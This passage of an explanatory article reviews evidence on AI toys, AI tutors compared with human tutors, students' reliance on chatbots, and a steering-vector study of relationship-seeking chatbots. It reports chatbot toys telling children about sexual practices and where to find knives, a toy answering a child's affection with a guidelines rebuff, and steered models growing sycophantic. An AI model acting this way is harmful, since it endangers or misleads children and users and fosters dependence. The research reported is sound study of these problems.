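Before publication, OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it did not permit anyone under 13 to use its models, and pointed to rules that require companies building on those models to keep children safe. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after the report came out, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. The National (2025) reports that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. By December the bear was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual practices. Miriat did not answer NBC's request for comment.

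Fixing one bear did not prevent similar failures elsewhere. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG later found more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT. PIRG's researchers also posed as a toy company and built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes. Most AI companies asked them for little more than an email address, a credit card and a ticked box.

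In November 2026, PIRG published tests of seven more chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, that failed in much the same way as Kumma. The panda gave the researchers a list of ten places to find knives, and both toys' filters became less reliable in long conversations. Toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the tested toys. This was a few weeks before California was due to pause sales of such toys for under-16s. In both years, companies acted after an outside group had embarrassed them by testing the toys, which was too late to protect families who had already bought one.

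### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge filmed 14 children, aged three to five, playing with Curio's soft toy Gabbo at children's centres in London to see how they responded. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using drawing to help the conversation. Gabbo avoided the failures that PIRG had found in Kumma. *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* notes that Gabbo did not talk about drugs, but it was often a poor playmate.

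The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* gives several examples. When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," it misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen. Arthur's mother also misunderstood her son, but unlike Gabbo, she kept trying.

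The children still hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it. One five-year-old who said this was reminded to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided", apparently because of a safeguard. Designers need to avoid rebuffing a child in this way without encouraging the false belief that the toy loves her back. A reply could be kind without claiming feelings, and could also suggest telling a parent, but the toy would first have to interpret the child's words correctly.

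Goodacre worries that children may confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. She accepts that the hugs may only reflect a vivid imagination. Children hug ordinary teddy bears too, and the researchers had no comparison group playing with one. Each child was meeting Gabbo for the first time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the affection or the frustration would last. Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said they wanted to buy the toy if it was sold.

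### What the machine replaces

That parent would find very little research on what to expect. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found seven relevant studies of toys for children aged five and under, and little or no evidence about the toys' effects on development or mental health. According to JMIR, all seven were published between 2019 and 2022, before language models became widespread. Trials of AI reading partners are better controlled, but they mainly measure how well a child has understood a particular story, which does not show whether she will speak better or ask for more stories a year later. *AI vs. Parent* shows that longer studies are possible. It covers 150 literacy sessions at home over six weeks, though with only ten children.

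Long-term effects will also depend on what children would otherwise have been doing. Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay, quoted in OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), fears that AI toys will displace time with people and play that uses all the senses. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that in good play the child does 90% of the work and the toy 10%, a rule that AI toys often break. A child can give a silent teddy bear any voice and have it join in pretend play, such as opening an imaginary present.

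AI can add to a parent's reading instead of replacing it. In *We are stronger together* (2026), a study of reading designed to teach mathematics, children who read with a parent and a robot together gained the most mathematical language and also improved in numeracy. Those who read with the robot alone gained less mathematical language and did not improve in numeracy. An AI that reads on evenings when everyone is busy gives a child an extra story. If it takes over the bedtime story from a willing parent, the child may understand the plot just as well but laugh less and talk less about it.

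## AI tutors compared with human tutors: the 2026 GRE study

Carl Shulman's argument for robot nannies began with the benefits of individual tutoring, and much of the hope for AI tutors also comes from them. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils in an ordinary class, which would put the average tutored pupil ahead of roughly 98% of the class. Few schools or families can afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper way to get the same result. He called this the "two-sigma problem", after the Greek letter for a standard deviation.

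Bloom relied mainly on three-week experiments by two doctoral students. Unlike pupils in the ordinary classes, the tutored pupils also had to correct their mistakes and retake short tests until they reached a high mark, so tutoring alone may not explain the gap. Later estimates are much smaller. VanLehn's review *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring* (2011) put the effect of human tutors at about 0.79 SD and that of the best tutoring software of the time at 0.76. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), who pooled randomised trials of tutoring for schoolchildren, found an effect of 0.37 SD. That is still large for education, where a typical trial finds about 0.10 SD, according to a benchmark cited by Eedi, a London company that makes maths software for schools.

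### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct comparison of AI and human tutors so far, tested tutoring with adults for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. Each student took a 27-question test in either mathematics (the Quantitative section) or English (Verbal) and spent about five minutes reviewing mistakes. Students were randomly assigned to spend the next hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. Everyone then took a second test without help.

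Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for the tests, because old ones might have been in the models' training data. They made two versions, and about half the students took them in each order, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning.

The analysis covers 2,383 students. Because 86 of them did both sections, there were 2,469 sessions: 2,139 with an AI tutor, 140 with a human and 190 with the videos. Each section had 13 AI tutors, all general-purpose models with fairly short instructions. They planned a lesson around the student's mistakes, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. The human tutors taught by video call, and all had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years.

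### What "equivalent" means

As with the smart speaker and the adult reader, finding no clear difference between two tutors does not show that they are equally good. To test for equivalence, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole range of plausible differences falls within that limit.

Northcutt and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 SD of the students' learning gains. This came to 4.09 percentage points, or about 1.1 questions out of 27. Students with an AI tutor improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, which is about a sixth of a question. The plausible range fell within the limit for both sections combined and for Quantitative, but not for Verbal:

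| Section | AI gain minus human gain (points) | Plausible range | Limit | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |
| Quantitative | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |

The whole range for Verbal is below zero, so the human tutors were probably better at teaching it, by around half a question.

A limit of 4 points is generous for a single hour of teaching. Students with human tutors improved by only about 7 points more than students who watched the videos, so an AI tutor could have been less than half as useful as a human and still have counted as equivalent. In fact, even at the bottom of the plausible range for both sections, students with AI tutors improved by only about 2 points less than students with human tutors.

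The evidence on the human tutors is limited because nine tutors per section taught the 140 sessions, and one unusually good or bad tutor affects the results of everyone they teach. After allowing for this, the researchers had so little independent information that the plausible range is itself uncertain. Their combined result held when they left out the students who had done both sections, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. But a simpler analysis of each section, which did not adjust for students' starting scores, failed to establish equivalence even in Quantitative.

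### How much the students learned

After adjustment for starting scores, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. On a 27-question test, that is about 1.7 more correct answers, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.2. Students' scores on the first test had an SD of about 20 percentage points, so the extra gain was roughly 0.3 SD. This is close to the gains in modern trials of human tutoring and far below the 2 SD that Bloom reported.

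Some of the gain may have come from practice. Students with an AI tutor answered an average of 21 practice problems, and Northcutt and colleagues had no group that worked through problems without a tutor. In the Quantitative section, students who got more practice problems right also improved more, but fast learners would tend to do both. The experiment therefore shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour of irrelevant videos, but not how much the conversation added to a good set of exercises.

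The students took the second test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. A mathematics experiment with a delayed test gives some reason for caution. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help after a mistake made students more likely to succeed on their next attempt. On the delayed test, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised.

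The GRE students were also a select group. All were adults who could read and write English, 83% were aged 18 to 24, and each received $50 for finishing. The researchers excluded 186 AI sessions, mainly because the student had sent too few messages or tried too few problems. Restoring nearly all of these sessions hardly changed the comparison with human tutors. But because the students were paid to sit through an hour of tutoring, the results may not apply to pupils who can ignore the tutor.

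Handshake AI, which employs the researchers and paid for the study, recruits people to help train AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the success of AI. It has published the data and code, so others can check the analysis. The study did not test the strongest models available by the end of 2026, and newer models may teach better.

### The cost of a point

Northcutt and colleagues calculated what each tutor cost per percentage point of improvement. The cheapest was Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model that anyone can download. It cost $0.067 a session, and its students improved by an average of 12.7 points, so each point cost about $0.0052. The researchers assumed that human tutors charged $75 an hour. Their students improved by 15.6 points, so each point cost $4.81, or 918 times as much.

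The gain in this calculation is the second score minus the first, so it includes whatever students got from reviewing their mistakes and getting used to the test, as well as from the tutor. Students who watched the videos improved by about 7.8 points. After adjustment for starting scores, Gemma's students improved by 13.1 points and the human tutors' students by 14.9, so Gemma added about 5.3 points and the human tutors about 7.1. On that basis, an extra point cost about 1.3 cents with Gemma and $10.56 with a human. Both prices more than double, but the ratio between them only falls to about 840, because it comes almost entirely from the difference between 7 cents and $75.

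The $75 is one test-preparation company's advertised hourly rate, which has to cover a tutor's time. The 7 cents covers only running the model, and leaves out profit and the cost of building the software and supporting its users. Still, a company that charged $5 an hour for an AI tutor would be charging one-fifteenth of the human tutor's rate.

More expensive AI tutors were not clearly better. The most expensive, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21.24 a session, but the researchers detected no difference in learning among the 12 AI tutors they compared across both sections. When they tested each of the 12 separately against the human tutors, six, including Gemma, counted as equivalent. Gemma only just passed, with a plausible range that reached 3.93 points below the human tutors. The researchers did not correct for running 12 tests, which made it more likely that at least one tutor passed by luck.

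### A tutor compared with a class

Most students have a class but no tutor, so comparing AI tutors with classes is closer to the choice they face. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together with help from instructors. On tests taken straight afterwards, the typical gain was more than twice as large with the AI, and most students spent less time on the AI lesson than on the class.

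Every student tried both, so differences between students cannot explain the result. But the AI tutor worked with one student at a time and let the student set the pace, as a human tutor would, while instructors had to divide their time among a whole class. The researchers had also given the AI worked solutions and detailed teaching instructions. The trial shows that a carefully built AI tutor can teach a prepared lesson better than a good class can, but it does not compare AI tutors with human tutors.

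A trial that followed students to their final course grades had the opposite result. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at an American public university. Access to an AI tutor built into a course lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, and students participated much less in the course's online activities. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that the tutor may have displaced other ways of learning, which could not happen in a supervised hour.

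### Schoolchildren with a supervised AI tutor

Evidence on schoolchildren comes mainly from Eedi's mathematics platform. Its multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a particular misunderstanding, so the software can show a tutor what a pupil has probably misunderstood. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, reports a seven-week trial on the platform of LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

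When pupils in one group got the first question of a topic wrong, they received a written hint. Pupils in the other group had a text conversation with a tutor. For each conversation, chance decided whether the human tutor wrote the messages alone or checked messages that LearnLM had drafted. The pupil's screen looked the same either way. The success rates were:

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question of the next topic |
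|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second attempt is weak evidence of learning, because the pupil has just discussed that question. Results on the next topic are a better test, and pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better there than those tutored by humans. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's, so the difference could be due to chance.

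The human tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, usually an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to move on when LearnLM suggested going deeper. About 20% of the edits changed the tone. The pupils learned from an AI working with an experienced teacher who noticed when they were losing patience, so the result may not hold for an AI on its own.

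Three of the five tutors the LearnLM team interviewed said they had picked up ideas from LearnLM's questions. If they used these ideas in their own conversations, the trial may have understated the difference between LearnLM and the human tutors.

### The larger trial

In 2026 Eedi and Google DeepMind ran a bigger trial. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it began with 1,525 pupils in ten UK secondary schools. Each pupil had one kind of help throughout: practice questions and recorded explanations, a human tutor, an AI tutor, or an AI tutor that also had information about the pupil's past work. Human tutors again checked the AI's messages.

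The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports results for 1,179 pupils. After a mistake, pupils with any kind of tutor got a similar question right 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 43% for pupils with the standard practice and explanations. The AI and human tutors did about equally well, so LearnLM's lead from the first trial did not reappear.

Tutoring helped pupils with the problem they were working on, but it made no difference on Star Maths, a broad standardised test that 916 of them took before and after the ten weeks. Pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with the standard help, and pupils with a human tutor scored slightly lower. They may have covered less material because they spent longer on each mistake. The pupils with the standard help had plenty of practice, unlike the GRE students who watched videos, so this was a tougher comparison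 for tutoring.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Pupils used the platform for one lesson of about half an hour a week, roughly five hours in total, and spoke to a tutor only after a mistake. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the company's preregistered plan, estimated a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between the two AI tutors but only a 59% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. Those estimates assumed 1,200 pupils, but fewer took both tests.

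Giving the AI tutor more information about each pupil did not clearly help either. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that the AI probably already had enough, because it had information about the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer. Information about the mistake may be all a tutor needs to correct an error with fractions, which is relevant to Shulman's hope that a machine would teach better by knowing a child well.

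Girls with tutors tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without, while boys with tutors did worse than boys without, especially if the tutor was human. The researchers regard this as tentative. They suggest that some boys may have seen a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure. If so, a tutor that is always available could discourage some of the children it is meant to help.

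Other recent research also suggests that AI has not fully replaced human teachers. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, and Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that one AI tool in the study struggled to give good feedback. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* followed 635 American pupils, mostly aged 10 to 14, who used AI tutoring alone in the autumn and had human tutors as well in the spring. With the human tutors, they spent 25% more time working and their standardised test scores grew 61% more. Other changes between the two terms could explain part of that improvement.

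Human supervision also removes much of the saving that makes AI tutors attractive. Groot called it expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI talks to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. *Bridging the Gap*, the trial's registered plan, estimates that the trial can reliably detect effects of about 0.17 to 0.24 SD or more, so it could miss a benefit of 0.10 SD, the typical effect size in education.

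## What students can do once the AI is taken away: the Turkish mathematics experiment

The AI tutors in the GRE study and on Eedi's platform had instructions to teach, but a pupil doing homework with an ordinary chatbot can just ask for the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of this at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023.

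### Practice with GPT-4, then an exam without it

About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic on the board. The students then worked through practice problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try hard at each.

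The classes differed only in how students practised. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a laptop with GPT Base, OpenAI's GPT-4 in a plain chat window. It was told to tutor students but also to do as they asked, so it usually gave the answer to anyone who wanted it. A third group had GPT Tutor, the same model with the teachers' solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give small hints and never the full solution.

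One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically reply with a solution. GPT Tutor would ask what the student had tried. If she hadn't tried anything, it would ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would tell her that she had not yet rearranged the equation into the form that shows the slope.

The main analysis covers 839 students. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results for each group, which come to the following marks out of 100 after adjustment for students' previous grades and other differences:

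| Practised with | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (plain GPT-4) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

### Why one result has two sizes

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 marks lower in the exam than students who had practised without AI, who averaged 32.1 marks. Newspapers and other researchers usually quote this loss as 17% (5.4 / 32.1). It is also quoted as −0.19 SD, because scores in the group without AI had a standard deviation of 27.7 marks (5.4 / 27.7 is about 0.19). The figure of −0.01 SD is for GPT Tutor, whose students scored 0.4 marks lower than the group without AI.

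The percentage loss looks worse than the loss in marks mainly because the exam was hard and average marks were low. If the class had averaged 80, a loss of 5.4 marks would have been under 7%. Relative to the spread of marks, the loss puts the average GPT Base student ahead of about 42% of the students who had no AI, instead of 50%. The loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 marks, and a simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance gave a loss of 3.5.

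Students using GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students with only a textbook, but did no better in the exam. The plausible difference in exam scores ranges from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better. The hints therefore prevented the harm but had no detectable benefit, although both versions would have seemed successful from the practice scores alone. Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the experiment cannot show whether the losses would add up over a year.

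### How the answer gets in the way

To find the parallel line, a student has to remember that parallel lines share a slope, work out the slope, and find the line with that slope that passes through the point. Doing this, and perhaps getting it wrong first, prepares her for a similar problem in the exam. If the AI shows her the equation before she starts, she can copy it and get the practice marks without taking any of those steps.

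Another possible explanation was that GPT Base had taught students bad mathematics. When Bastani and colleagues asked it each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no sign that students did especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, as would be expected if its faulty reasoning had misled them. They also expected students who read the solutions to catch arithmetic errors more often than logical ones. Both kinds of error lowered practice marks by similar amounts, which suggests that students were copying.

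The chat logs are consistent with this. In the first session, about two thirds of students' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the question or asked for the answer. By the fourth session, students with GPT Tutor most often opened with an answer they had worked out themselves. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, so students who copied from it would earn more marks in the practice sessions but would not learn any more.

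Students who had used GPT Base did not notice the loss. After the exam, they rated their learning and performance no lower than students without AI rated theirs. Those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done better than students without AI, but they had not. Both groups said they would give up two to four more minutes of exam time for the AI's help than students who had practised without it. Students' enthusiasm for a tutor is therefore poor evidence that it works.

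### An ordinary chatbot that helped

Access to a plain chatbot doesn't always have this effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They chose at random which students could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test without it, and nearly all came back about a week later for another test and essay that they hadn't been told to expect.

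Students who could use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher on a second test a week later (0.21 SD). Neither figure is very secure. More students with ChatGPT than without it admitted to getting unauthorised help during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating on the second test, but the plausible range for that gain just includes zero.

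The kind of task may explain much of the difference from the Turkish results. Copying an equation gives a student no practice at finding one, whereas an explanation of carbon capture contains some of the knowledge being tested. The undergraduates also wanted explanations more often than anything else, and those with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. But they had little else to do in the laboratory, and Contractor and Reyes caution that students elsewhere may use AI to finish early and spend the time on something other than learning.

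A research assistant read the students' conversations and sorted them by use. Forty-six students had used ChatGPT as a tutor, seven had used it to write for them, and 20 had done both. A week later, the students who had used it as a tutor were still 0.24 SD ahead of the group without AI on the test, while the seven who had it write for them were 0.24 SD behind. The week before, graders had rated those seven students' essays 1.5 SD better than those of the group without AI, but now their essays were slightly worse than that group's.

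This second comparison is not randomised, because students were randomly given access to ChatGPT but chose how to use it. Those who had it write their essay may have cared less about the topic, and might have forgotten more of it by the following week whatever tool they had used. There were also only seven of them, so their true test result could plausibly be anywhere from 1 SD below the group without AI to 0.5 SD above it. It is also uncertain which students belong in this group, since a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 in it. The students who did both had the largest gain on the first test, so letting the AI do some of the writing did not stop them learning.

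Experiments that randomly steer people towards one use or the other provide firmer evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, steering people towards using AI as a tutor raised the scores they later got without it by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four was the Turkish experiment, in which students given hints outscored students given plain GPT-4 by 0.18 SD. In one of the two that failed, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

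### Better programs, no more knowledge

The other failure was a programming trial at the Technical University of Munich, which enrolled 452 students and gave them 90 minutes for a Java exercise. One group used Iris, an AI tutor that gives hints but withholds full solutions, another used ChatGPT, and a third had only the web. Both AI groups wrote better programs than the web-only group, but neither gained more on a supervised test of knowledge. Contractor and Reyes calculated the differences as −0.07 standard deviations for Iris and −0.01 for ChatGPT.

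Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) warns of a "comfort trap", in which instant solutions make progress feel smooth and hide how little the student is learning. But the students with ChatGPT learned about as much as those with no AI, so the test detected no harm from the trap. The analysis covers only 275 of the 452 students, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Only Iris increased students' interest in the work for its own sake.

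Professionals can lose more than students when they learn with AI. InfoQ (2026) describes a trial by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner than those without, a difference that could be due to chance, and did substantially worse on a quiz afterwards. Engineers who had asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. They too had chosen how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the engineers themselves.

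### When teachers design the help

A much larger trial, with 7,200 students in 55 classes, found gains. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build AI tools for their own courses. The researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. Some instructors made tutors for exam practice, and others had students question simulated people and organisations. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 SD when they compared students, though the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

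Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, two of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment, also worked on this trial. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer, as GPT Tutor had done. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best. Instructors who build their own tools may teach with more enthusiasm, which would also raise scores.

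Schoolchildren have also gained in lessons run by teachers. Contractor and Reyes review a trial in Sierra Leone in which mathematics classes used a teaching mode of Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The 1,423 pupils took a test without AI, and those who had used Gemini scored 0.26 SD higher. In Nigeria, secondary pupils who practised English with a chatbot in teacher-guided sessions scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's ordinary exam. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD for British pupils revising science with Medly, an AI tutor. That evidence is weaker, because 31% of the pupils never took the final test and more dropped out of the group without Medly.

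### Choosing the next problem

A tutor also decides what a pupil should try next. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making that choice in a five-month Python programming course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose each problem for the other half.

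After each problem, the program estimated how well the student had mastered the topic, based on how many serious attempts she had needed and whether she had asked the chatbot questions to understand the problem or just to get the answer. It then simulated many sequences of problems, picked the one that should teach her most, and gave her the first problem in it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems the program had chosen scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam with no devices (plausible range 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

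Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling by assuming that pupils normally progress by 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. That rate comes from broad skills tests, so it is only a rough guide for an exam on one course. Every student had the chatbot, so the trial also does not compare AI with no AI. Extra information about each pupil did not clearly help Eedi's AI tutor in its conversations, but the Taipei program used such information to set each student's work. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the program spent longer on them, and the researchers think this extra effort produced the gain.

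### Pupils who never log in

Students with a certificate or a grade at stake have a reason to keep working that small children with a reading app may lack. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI literacy platform with 355 American primary school pupils, most of them from poor families. Each pupil was supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone and others in small groups with a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

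Among pupils without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the platform. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the platform's provider recommended 30. The pupils who used it tended to be the stronger readers. Most of these children rarely or never used their machine tutor, even though, as Carl Shulman points out, such a tutor can always be available.

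Pupils with helpers used the platform for one to four minutes more a week and read 71% to 80% more stories, even though the helpers spent up to half of each session on greetings and reflection. In one district the helpers were themselves middle school pupils. Robinson and colleagues therefore show that a friendly person can get children to use the software more. Reading scores did not improve, but the extra use over the whole trial came to only about 22 minutes in one district and 98 in the other, which is too little to show whether the software teaches children to read.

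Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that began in Austin, Texas, divides the school day between software and adults in a similar way. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic subjects with software that adapts to their progress. Adults called guides coach and motivate them instead of giving lessons, and the rest of the day goes to projects and practical skills. The school says, based on standardised test results, that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others.

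There appears to be no independent trial of this model. We cannot tell from the school's own results how much is due to the software, the guides or the families, who have chosen an unusual school and in many cases pay tens of thousands of dollars a year for it. Their children might progress quickly at any school. The literacy trials are the closest independent test of software that teaches while people motivate, but their schedule called for only about two half-hour sessions a week, whereas Alpha's guides have all day with students. A fair test would offer places by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers.

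### Which kinds of reliance do harm

The Turkish students failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already had or becoming emotionally dependent on a companion, as some people do. The clearest danger for learners is relying on AI for answers they are meant to practise finding themselves. *Training to Code with Generative AI* (2024) found the same pattern among students learning to program. They learned more if they asked for explanations and less if they asked for solutions, and being able to copy and paste encouraged them to ask for solutions. The Taipei platform had switched off copying and pasting.

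Relying on AI for explanations seems to do no such damage and often helps. Letting a program choose their problems didn't hurt the Taipei students either, and pupils normally leave that choice to a teacher anyway. Handing over work can also be harmless when it isn't what the student is trying to learn. A biology student who has a chatbot correct her spelling may learn less spelling but just as much biology, and the loss matters only if she will ever need to spell without help.

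Bastani and colleagues accept that calculators and typing also made old skills less necessary. But they argue that chatbots can replace a far wider range of thinking and are often wrong, so users need the skill to check the result. Since 2023, better models have made errors less common but can replace even more kinds of thinking.

Saving time on homework with AI is a useful warning sign that a student may be learning less. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the exam losses linked to AI fell mainly on those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as pupils without AI. FutureEd's *From the Field* quotes a researcher who calls skipping mental work "cognitive surrender" and fears it is spreading from mathematics to writing and science.

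A tutor that gives only hints can prevent this only while the pupil keeps using it. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to keep students off other websites. A pupil at home can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, and the Turkish students' answers suggest that she would not notice she was learning less. A parent or teacher can check whether she has learned the method by asking her to solve a similar problem on paper, with the laptop closed.

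## Four weeks with a chatbot built to seek a relationship

An adult who confides in a chatbot every evening may form an emotional bond with it and come to depend on it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom to study how such a bond develops. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship and measured the effects over a month.

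### Turning one trait up or down

The researchers could have made the chatbot warm or distant with written instructions, as companies do when they turn a general assistant into a companion, but users can often override such instructions. In one test, simulated users asked halfway through a conversation for a different manner, such as a more tool-like one, and models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

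Kirk and colleagues instead altered the workings of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same message. One reply sought a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had its own experiences, while the other was formal and impersonal. They used these pairs to train a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made impersonal ones more likely.

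The steered model replaces the activations at that layer, h, with h + λv, where v is the vector and λ sets how strongly it is applied. The trials set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model is unchanged, positive values make it seek a relationship, and negative values make it avoid one. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, it shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

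A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed warmer at higher settings and that its replies stayed coherent. However, higher settings also made the model more flattering. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. Some of the effects on users may therefore come from flattery.

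### A month of conversations

In the main trial, about 2,000 people talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomised whether people discussed their own lives or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between daily and single conversations are less reliable than comparisons between settings.

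The table compares people in the daily trial who used the two relationship-seeking versions with those who used the two relationship-avoiding ones. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference (points) | How the difference changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 | Shrank |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 | Little change |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 | Shrank |
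| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Grew |
| AI more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Little change |
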